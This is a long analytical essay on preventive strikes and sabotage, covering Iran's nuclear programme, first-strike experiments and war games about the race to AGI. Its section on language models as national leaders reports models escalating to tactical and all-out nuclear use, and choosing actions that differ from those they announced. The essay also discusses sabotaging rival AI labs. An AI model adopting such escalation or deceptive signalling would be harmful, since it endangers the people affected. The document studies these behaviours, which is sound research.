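By 2010 Iran had thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it, in a partly buried plant at Natanz. That year security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that made some centrifuges run at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created it. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from a few months to about two years, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising.

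Secret sabotage cannot deter in the ordinary way, because the victim does not know that anyone is threatening it. Once Iran learned of Stuxnet, it tightened its computer security and built up its own hacking forces, but it did not stop enriching uranium. Stuxnet may have had more effect on Israel. American officials reportedly hoped the operation would persuade Israel there was an alternative to bombing.

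In 2009 Iran admitted that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, under a mountain near the city of Qom. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, argued in 2011 and 2012 that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity". Once enough centrifuges were running at Fordow, he argued, Israel's aircraft could no longer stop the programme, even if Iran had not yet decided to build a bomb. Barak's deadline was therefore the date on which Israel's threat to attack would lose its force, possibly years before Iran had a weapon.

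The United States could wait until Iran tried to make a weapon, because American bombers could carry a 13,600-kilogram bomb designed to reach deeply buried targets. Israel had nothing comparable, so it had less time to act. Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary, said in early 2012 that Iran would need about a year to produce a weapon after deciding to, and another year or two to put it on a missile. President Barack Obama described military action as a last resort, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said around the same time that "none of us can afford to wait much longer".

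Israel could have relied on the American threat after its own had expired, but only if it believed that an American president would carry it out. Suppose that an Israeli strike in 2012 had a 50% chance of stopping the programme and a later American one had an 80% chance. Leaving aside the harm each attack would cause, Israel would do better to wait only if it put the chance of an American attack above 62.5%. Obama told an interviewer in March 2012 that he did not bluff, partly to raise that estimate and so keep Israel from starting a war because its own time to strike was running out.

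Israel did not attack. Barak later said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to, but that the head of the armed forces thought his forces were not ready in 2010, two senior ministers objected in 2011, and the timing clashed with a joint exercise with the United States in 2012. Others suspect that the threat was at least partly a bluff aimed at Western governments. If so, it had some success, because fear of an Israeli attack helped win support for much harsher sanctions on Iranian oil.

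In September 2012 Netanyahu drew a new red line at the United Nations, saying that Iran must not complete the stage of enriching uranium to 20%. He expected it to do so by the following summer. Iran then turned part of its 20% uranium into a form suitable for reactor fuel and kept the rest just below the amount needed for one bomb. Iran seems to have taken the threat seriously, but it limited only its stock of 20% uranium and went on installing centrifuges, which the red line did not cover.

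Negotiations then relieved the time pressure. Iran gave up its uranium enriched to 20% under an interim agreement in 2013, and in a 2015 deal with the major powers it agreed to stop enriching at Fordow and to let inspectors monitor its centrifuges. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from that deal in 2018.

Barak was right that Fordow would be beyond Israel's reach, and the Americans were right that they could still strike later. In 2025, American bombers had to attack the site. Neither point settles whether waiting was wise. Waiting gave diplomacy time to produce the 2015 deal, but by 2025 Iran had more advanced centrifuges and far more highly enriched uranium than in 2012.

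### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Sabotage had continued in the meantime, and two of Iran's responses mattered later. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran began digging a new site into a nearby peak, which outsiders call Pickaxe Mountain. In April 2021 another attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, cut the power at Natanz. Within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet. Weapons need about 90%, but most of the work of reaching that level is already done at 60%.

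By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a new agreement. Israel attacked on 13 June, the sixty-first day, although another round of talks was planned for that weekend. Israel argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors still had access to Iran's declared sites, said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Israel also had an unusual opportunity to attack, because the previous year it had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, and both might recover.

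Twenty years of threats had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium, though they may have helped to stop it from building a bomb. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and Iran then spent two decades close to being able to build a bomb without building one. It was attacked nonetheless, and governments in its position now have less reason to expect that restraint will keep them safe.

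The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Early American estimates of how long this would delay Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. As of October 2026, even Israel did not claim that Iran was enriching uranium, so the attacks have stopped known production for well over a year.

The existing uranium is harder to account for. According to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), the IAEA and Western powers believed in February 2026 that most of it was intact. The following month the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, estimated that slightly more than 200 kg was in tunnels at Isfahan, with some also at Natanz. The Isfahan uranium alone would be enough for four or five weapons. Iran would need few centrifuges to finish enriching it, and nobody outside Iran knows how many it has or where they are. Inspectors lost track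 of the machines after the 2015 deal collapsed.

Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency had to rely on satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels but not what the vehicles were carrying. Iran had told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack, but inspectors have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is.

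In Bas and Coe's model, a lack of information about a rival's weapons programme is most alarming when the rival has already completed the easier step and needs only one more success. Iran is now close to that position. The Israeli and American attacks removed most of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but the two countries also lost most of their ability to show that Iran was not building a bomb.

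Iran has been digging as well. Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli defence official, thinks work at Pickaxe Mountain sped up after June 2025 (Israel National News, *Where did another enrichment site in Iran come from?*). Analysts in Washington have also identified a new fortified site inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that ground clearance began there in December 2025 and that construction has been unusually fast. The analysts think the site may be for missiles. Because they can't rule out a nuclear purpose, an Israeli or American planner may have to treat it as nuclear.

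The threat of a second attack did not persuade Iran to accept a deal. In February 2026 Trump gathered forces in the region while American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva. Their third round of talks that year ended on 26 February without agreement, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, this time striking Tehran and other cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not lead to a final agreement. Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) quotes an Iranian commander as saying that by early December only five or six ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war.

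Wallace (2026) reported in *Trump suggests Iran strikes could resume next year if peace talks fail* that Iran still refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad and that Trump has suggested he may resume the war in 2027. Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's atomic energy commission for over forty years, believes the strikes delayed Iran's programme substantially. But he told Israel National News, in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the damage might hold Iran back for no more than another two or three years, because it still has the people, the knowledge and most of the equipment. If he is right, Israel and the United States will have to decide again before the end of the decade whether to attack, with better-protected targets and poorer intelligence.

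Iran has not yet built a bomb and may never build one. To do so, it would have to move its uranium, enrich it and make a weapon while Israeli and American intelligence watched for signs of the work. The strikes may have convinced Iran's leaders that they need a bomb but would not survive trying to get one.

### Data centres in the Gulf

Iran's retaliation also hit commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment.

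Amazon rents out computing power to other companies, so the failures caused outages at banks, payment firms and a popular taxi and delivery app. Amazon designs each region to keep working if it loses one group of data centres, but in the Emirates the drones disabled two of the three groups. Many customers restored their services within hours or days by moving their work to other countries. The buildings took far longer to restore, as Amazon had warned, and weeks later it was still advising customers to run their work elsewhere.

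These were wartime attacks on the infrastructure of an enemy's partners. Iranian media linked the Bahrain site to American military and intelligence work, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to hold back anyone's AI development. Iran made no prior threat that the owners could have averted by stopping a project. The attacks show that cheap drones can put a large data centre out of action for weeks, and that a customer with copies of its data elsewhere may lose very little. It is unclear how far either point applies to a laboratory training an advanced AI system.

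### Weak targets and strong ones

Nearly all the attacked states in this record were weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. Iraq could not retaliate effectively against Israel in 1981, and Syria chose not to in 2007. Iran could do a great deal of economic damage in 2026 but could not threaten to destroy the United States. *Unfair Fights* argues in its abstract that preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is larger, because the stronger side can be more confident of winning and expects to lose less. Two states close to parity have less reason to fight, even if one is about to overtake the other.

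The record would also omit any threat that deterred a government from ever starting a weapons programme, and any sabotage that the victim mistook for an accident.

Governments have occasionally considered attacking the nuclear plants of a state that already had the bomb. The Soviet Union considered it in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. China had only a small arsenal at the time. Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a strike, and China's leaders took this seriously enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert. They agreed to talks about the border but kept building nuclear weapons.

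India and Pakistan are the closest case to two rivals threatening each other's programmes at the same time. In the 1980s each considered bombing the other's nuclear plants, and each could expect the other to retaliate in kind. In 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January. The agreement allowed both to continue their weapons programmes, and in May 1998 both tested nuclear bombs.

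## Laboratory and survey experiments on striking first

Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time and see how it affects the decision to strike first. Historians cannot do this with a real crisis. They cannot rerun June 1967 with Egypt's aircraft under cover, for example, so they cannot tell how much the exposed aircraft contributed to the war. The experiments, however, involve only volunteers and small sums of money. In most of them, two strangers at separate computers can each reduce the other's earnings, and the researchers vary who can strike, what a strike costs or how the balance of power will shift.

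### Pressing a button out of fear

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each player 1,500 yen and one minute to decide whether to press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If nobody pressed, both kept all their money. An attack could not earn anyone money, which ruled out greed as a motive. A player might still attack out of fear, or out of spite, since the attacker would end up with more money than the victim.

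Half of the 32 players pressed the button when both players in a pair could strike. When only one player in each pair had a working button, just one of 26 pressed it, so spite explains very little of the striking. With so few players, the true rate in the first case might be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, but it is clearly far above one in 26.

The game has two stable outcomes. A player who is sure the other will wait should wait, and one who is sure the other will press should try to press first. If each is equally likely to be faster when both press, pressing loses less on average once the chance that the other will press exceeds about 18%. Half of the players pressed, so a player who waited would have lost 500 yen on average, and one who pressed would have lost 325. Fear of an attack was therefore justified, although Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes the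 players as having no reasonable expectation of one.

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each started with 1,000 yen, then about $9, and the victim of an attack lost only 500, which raised the threshold for pressing from 18% to 33%. Of the students, 19% pressed, and most of them would have done better to wait. The smaller loss may explain the lower rate, as the F/S calculation would predict. However, another experiment with 132 people at the original stakes had found that about 30% pressed, so some of the difference may be variation between samples.

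The students' questionnaire answers also suggest that fear was a motive. Those who pressed said they had worried more about the other player pressing first, averaging 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the rest. They answered after the game and may have been justifying themselves. But half of the 34 attackers said they would have been happier if both players had held back, and only five said they preferred a successful attack.

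Mifune and colleagues had also sorted the students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players attacked members of their own group just as often as members of the other. The fear did not depend on hostility between groups, which is usually strong between real rivals.

Only one of the 26 players with helpless opponents attacked. This result is relevant to Schelling's point that a player can become safer by visibly losing the ability to attack. Mifune and colleagues connect it to the dispute over Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which restricts the country's use of military force. The game can't settle that dispute, because its players could gain nothing by attacking, while a real aggressor might gain territory or concessions from a defenceless neighbour.

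### Weapons, parity and small leads

Abbink and de Haan (2014) introduced the first-strike game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, the fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust made the players considerably less hostile. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that fear led up to 80% of the players in the earlier experiment to strike.

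Players who cared only about money should never have struck. In the final round, they have no reason to strike because no later attack is possible. If nobody will strike then, nobody needs protection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument fails as soon as a player suspects that the other might strike out of malice or by mistake, much as a few opponents who attack regardless can start the spiral of fear described earlier.

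Abbink and colleagues added an arms race to this game, with 228 students in Australia who earned about AU$31.50 on average. In each of 12 rounds a player earned a few dollars and could buy one weapon for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. It ruined the other player if the attacker had more weapons, both players if they had the same number, and only the attacker if the attacker had fewer. Equal arsenals therefore gave both players a second-strike capability. The theory again predicts no strikes, and no spending on weapons.

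In the basic version, where players could see each other's arsenals, 13 of 29 pairs ended in a strike. In 12 pairs, both players bought a weapon in every round, so neither ever led, and none of these pairs fought. In the other 17 pairs, one player pulled ahead, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. The ability to retaliate deterred strikes almost perfectly, but players in the pairs that stayed at peace spent about AU$10 each on weapons they never used.

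Fear was probably not the only motive. Three of the 13 strikes came in the last round, when the weaker player could no longer threaten anyone. A player who expected an opponent to keep arming could also save money by paying AU$1.50 for a strike instead of AU$1 for another weapon in every remaining round.

Giving one player a head start of half a weapon made parity impossible, and the number of pairs in which a player struck rose to 21 of 30. Nine of the favoured players struck in the first round. In the button-pressing game, players had almost never attacked a helpless opponent, but that opponent could never become dangerous. Here a single purchase could reverse the lead. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a weapon apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half. This fits the idea that an insecure lead is more dangerous than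 a secure one. The gaps depended on the players' own choices, though, so perhaps the calmer players had more time to build larger ones.

When players could not see each other's arsenals, only three of 29 pairs fought, and one of the three attackers later said it had been a mistake. All three strikes ruined both players. In 16 pairs one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of those pairs fought.

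The students could not see whether the rival could hit back, so attacking meant risking their own survival. A government that bombs a suspected laboratory usually takes no such risk. A secret stock of missiles may therefore discourage a rival from attacking, even if a secret weapons project would alarm it. The finding does not necessarily contradict Debs and Monteiro, whose theory links secret arming to preventive war.

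In another version, one player again started half a weapon ahead, but the pair could also share AU$7 each round if they agreed on how to divide it. Seven of 26 pairs fought, compared with 21 of 30 without this trade. An attacker gave up all future gains from trade, which raises F.

### Bargaining with a rising player

These games test the fear of attack. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tests the fear of a worse peace later. In the experiment, 72 students played Fearon's bargaining model. Players had $1 to divide in each period, and fighting cost each player 20 cents. The rising player had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 70% chance after that.

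Tingley kept this shift the same throughout and varied the chance that the game would continue after each period. At 70%, the future is worth enough that the declining player should always fight at once. At 30%, the rising player can prevent a fight by offering about 73 cents. Among players who had already played the whole series of games once, 63% of first offers led to a fight when the chance of continuing was high, and 51% when it was low. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 70 cents, of which 61% led to a fight when the chance of continuing was high and 35% when it was low.

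Many of the fights that theory ruled out happened because the rising players made low offers, which averaged only 63 cents in the 30% condition even in the second series. The overall rates of fighting were almost identical in the first series, at 54% and 55%, and Tingley interprets the later gap as learning. Leaders may have more bargaining experience than students, but few get to practise decisions about preventive war 11 times before making a real one.

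In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied the shift in power, using a shorter game with students in Nanjing who earned about $10 on average. The players divide ten tokens in each of two stages, and the rising player makes the offers. If the declining player fights in either stage, the winner takes all 20 tokens and each side pays five. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and 30% in the second.

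With an 80% initial chance of winning, the declining player can expect 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting at once. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so theory predicts a fight every time. If the declining player's initial chance is 70% instead, fighting is worth only 9 tokens, so an offer of 9 or 10 should prevent a fight.

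| Version of the game | Predicted rate of early fighting | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: chance of winning falls from 80% to 30% | 100% | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift: from 70% to 30% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Rising player can make a binding second offer | 0% | 44.3% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | 0% | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | 100% | 71.8% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | 100% | 28.9% |
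| The same pair plays all 20 rounds | 100% | 37.4% |

The first five rows mostly differ in the predicted direction, but by far less than predicted. The smaller shift also leaves the declining player weaker at the start, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes made fighting less common. Caution could explain some of the unexpected peace, since ten tokens for certain may well seem better than a gamble worth 11 on average that loses five tokens a fifth of the time.

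Some declining players fought unexpectedly, even when accepting an offer would have earned them more on average. With the smaller shift, a quarter of those offered all ten tokens still fought, although fighting was worth only nine tokens to them on average. When the rising player could make a binding offer for the second stage, a total of 11 tokens should have been enough to prevent fighting, but 42% of offers totaled less. Even when the offer was high enough, 32% of declining players fought. Binding offers helped, but rising players still had to offer enough and declining players had to accept.

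Raising the cost of fighting worked better. When fighting cost each player nine tokens, only 8% of declining players fought after an offer of all ten tokens, and early fighting had nearly disappeared by the later rounds. Abbink and colleagues note that, awkwardly, the obvious way to make war this damaging is to build more destructive weapons.

Playing repeatedly with the same partner reduced fighting in the Nanjing experiment, whereas a longer future increased it in Tingley's. The two results are compatible. In the Nanjing experiment, the balance of power reset each round, so players could punish a partner who had treated them badly in the next one. In Tingley's game, a longer future meant more periods in which the declining player would be weak.

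### Time to talk

Two minutes of chat halved the rate of fighting, although nothing the players typed was enforceable. In the basic game, the rising player also announced a plan for the second stage, but these announcements had no detectable effect. The declining players were right to ignore them, since second-stage offers averaged less than half a token. With chat, many pairs appear to have agreed to take five tokens each in both stages. Declining players rejected a first offer of five only 31% of the time, compared with 66% without chat, even though they had to trust the rising player to offer another five in the second stage.

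Conversation can therefore make people believe promises that Fearon's argument implies they shouldn't trust. This is much less certain for governments, because they have more to gain from lying and more practice at it. But games that forbid talking probably overestimate how often people attack when they can talk.

The button-pressing game also leaves out deliberation. Nearly everyone who pressed in the original experiment did so within a second, because speed decided the outcome, whereas Kennedy spent days discussing the missiles in Cuba. But advisers may not always calm a leader. When researchers had three-person groups play the game, groups facing a single opponent attacked at the highest rate.

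Experimenters also tend to avoid words like "attack" and "weapon", and no one dies in the games. A student who would press a button to protect $9 might refuse if it meant killing someone, or might act sooner if a country's survival were at stake. The share of players who struck ranged from one in 26 to about 80% as the rules changed, so no single rate can be applied to a real crisis. The games do show that people will attack strangers who have done nothing to them, at a cost to themselves, because they fear being attacked first.

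### What the public would authorise

Researchers can use surveys to ask about killing directly, although the answers are hypothetical. In experiments that vary the details of a proposed military strike, Americans' support depends most on how many civilians they expect to die. They also prefer cyberattacks to conventional strikes even when the expected deaths and effectiveness are the same. A leader might therefore find it easier to justify hacking a rival's data centre than bombing it.

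There is little evidence on AI itself. A forum post, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, reports an experiment in which some participants read a scenario where their national security team saw a plausible existential threat and unanimously recommended an immediate military strike with all available capabilities. Of these participants, 38% authorised the strike. The wording encouraged them to say yes, since the imaginary advisers had no doubts, whereas Kennedy's advisers were divided. The post gives no rate for a scenario with weaker evidence or a smaller attack, so we can't tell what persuaded the 38%.

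The experiment mainly measured forecasts of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. Participants who read the scenario put the chance of a robust mutual pause in AI development at 19%, compared with 13% for those who did not, and the chance of mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres at 28%, compared with 23%. Thinking about a strike seems to have made a deal look more likely, though the combined result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

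Mikko ran a similar exercise, reported in *Mikko's Shortform*, in which Americans had to decide as president whether to attack China preemptively after a breakthrough in AI. The exercise did not significantly change their attitudes to international cooperation. However, the study had only about 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a real effect. People may also come to expect a deal without becoming keener on one.

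## War games and simulated crises

War games give players much more to think about than experiments in which a student presses a button to protect nine dollars, knowing almost nothing about the stranger at the other computer. The organisers describe a crisis, cast the players as leaders or advisers, and let them argue about what to do. This can reveal how people justify a first strike and which options they overlook. But organisers rarely run a game often enough to learn how common any outcome is, and the game's design affects what the players do.

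RAND's first political-military games, in the early 1950s, show how large that effect can be. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists ran separate simulations of the Cold War. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Emery attributes the difference mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. But the two games also had different players, so realism may not be the whole explanation.

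### Advising a president about AGI

RAND now runs a series of games about crises on the way to AGI. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team held 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to an average of roughly 13 people per session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players had to recommend a course of action to the American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support, saying it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI.

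The players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

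Nobody in the room could check these beliefs. The players also had to judge whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the American company was right about its own system. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. The State Department had answered a similar question about a Chinese nuclear bomb in a 1963 study, and its findings weakened the case for an attack, but a study of AGI could just as easily strengthen the case.

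Many of the proposals did not involve attacking anyone. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. A government can try to speed up its own AI development instead of disrupting its rival's, although the rival may find that alarming too.

Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, put players under more direct pressure to attack. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, RAND ran the scenario six times in 2025, with players acting as the president's cabinet-level security advisers. They learned that China had built an AI system that could find and repair weaknesses in software. As China used it, American spies began to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan. The evidence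 pointed to China but did not rule out a third party, or an AI that its operators no longer controlled.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access while they still could, and several argued in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. Others suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model itself. The time pressure came from the loss of America's means of attack, which would have happened even if China had only been trying to protect its own computers. The players knew they would lose access if they waited, but they had no reliable intelligence on what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable American models had got.

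The scenario's designers built in this closing window, so the sessions don't show how often one would appear. The players could also recommend sabotage without facing China's response. Still, people with relevant experience found the argument for acting early persuasive even though they did not know who had attacked them, and real advisers might well make the same argument.

### Sabotage without a stop

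In tabletop exercises about the race to superintelligence, including one based on the *AI 2027* scenario, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. MIRI reports that both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI had not yet seen a session in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes could halt AI development, but called the sample limited.

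The players' readiness to sabotage each other is better evidence than their failure to stop the other side. The players chose to attack, but the organisers of such an exercise have to decide how much damage an attack does. If the organisers assumed that a laboratory could recover in two months, running more sessions would not test that assumption.

Mutual sabotage can also be stable and still change the race. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If sabotage cuts both sides' speed by a quarter, they will need 32 and 40 months, so the American lead grows from six months to eight. If Chinese sabotage instead cuts American speed by 40%, both sides will need 40 months. The trailing side therefore has a reason to look for more damaging sabotage, and the leader has a reason to respond.

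In another part of RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, researchers ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited Americans' grievances about AI and eventually attacked AI infrastructure in the United States. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, hacking and physical sabotage, and to identify the attacker and agree on a response in time to be useful. An attacker that expects this confusion has less reason to fear retaliation, but the victim may also blame an uninvolved country.

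RAND has designed a game called Breakwater to study attacks on a rival's AI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that the game is meant to show when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, what calms or destabilises the race, and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks players will take. A competitor might attack to secure its own lead or to stop its rival from reaching AGI first. A rival's promise to slow down might satisfy a government with the second motive, but one that wants to dominate may take advantage of it.

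RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, and there is room for more games of this kind. In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still urging American policymakers to rehearse how they might keep China from reaching AGI and when they would step in.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run many more games if AI models play instead of people. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models act as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models in his study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

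In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had taken it would know the escalation was an accident.

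At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the rival's homeland. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and the other two occurred when accidents escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2.

Nuclear threats and attacks usually failed to make the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts upwards, for which the opponent's next move was known. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

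In one scenario about the fear of a first strike, Claude played against Gemini and chose to de-escalate, writing that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for preparations to attack. When Gemini and GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against each other, each launched an all-out attack within five turns, although GPT-5.2's was accidental.

These results come from three models that newer ones have since replaced. They are relevant to a government that might ask such a model for advice in a crisis, but they don't show what human leaders would do. Kennedy and Khrushchev were afraid of dying in a nuclear war and of killing millions of people. A language model can write about those fears without having any comparable reason to avoid nuclear war in a game.

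### Playing against a deadline

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, while the other 12 had an explicit deadline. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two sets of games. The table includes its highest level of escalation in a typical game, on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is tactical nuclear use, 850 is a threat of strategic attack and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

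| | Open-ended | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's use of tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's record against other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Claude's record against other models | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| Gemini's record against other models | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |
| All-out nuclear attacks by any model | 0 | 3 |
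| Average length of game | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |

GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline. Easier opponents therefore do not explain the change, although GPT-5.2 did face Gemini more often in the deadline games. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game, so a deadline did not make every model more aggressive.

GPT-5.2's opponents misread it partly because its restraint when it could safely wait was a poor guide to what it would do when waiting meant defeat. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then on the 19th chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military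 targets". An accident turned the campaign into all-out war.

Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. The other half ended earlier because one side had already won, so the pressure did not always build until the last moment.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate. The games with deadlines included struggles over a government's survival and fears of a nuclear first strike, while the open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to the higher stakes. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the stakes.

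The simulation may also exaggerate how much a deadline would encourage an attack. Nobody can retaliate after the game ends, so an attack on the last turn is unusually safe. Some players in the laboratory arms race likewise waited until the last round to strike. A government that bombs a rival's AI lab a week before its chance to do so expires still has to face the rival's response.

### Goals, rules and training

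Payne's scoring system also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that conceded while its rival escalated would normally lose territory. The scoring alone therefore gave the models a strong reason not to concede, though Payne suggests that training may have made them unwilling to, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation.

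The instructions may have had a similar influence. In every game about a shift in power, Payne found the models reasoning that they should act before an opportunity closed. But Claude justified its first move in one of these games by citing the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again", so the pattern is weak evidence that the models would have thought of preventive war on their own.

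A later experiment shows how much a model's goal might matter. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. At first the models set their own goals and made moves in their own words. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

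League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they treat the importance of the goal as a hypothesis. Their games also had no fixed menu of moves, unlike Payne's, and League and Dawson do not know which difference made play calmer. They contrast their hypothesis with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be right, because a model may have learned many arguments for escalation but use them only when told to win.

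This matters for AI advisers because governments will usually give them a goal. An official who asks a model how to stop a rival from reaching AGI has already assumed that letting it happen is not the best policy. Asking how to keep the country safe would leave that option open and might produce very different advice.

Earlier studies don't settle whether models or people are more warlike. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

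The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) found the opposite in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. The AI-run American security council was more cautious than the human one, which escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. Americans also played the Chinese side, and the institute warns that they may have assumed China would think as they did. RAND's AGI games are open to a related objection when every player advises an American president, because nobody has to decide how frightened China would be.

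## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

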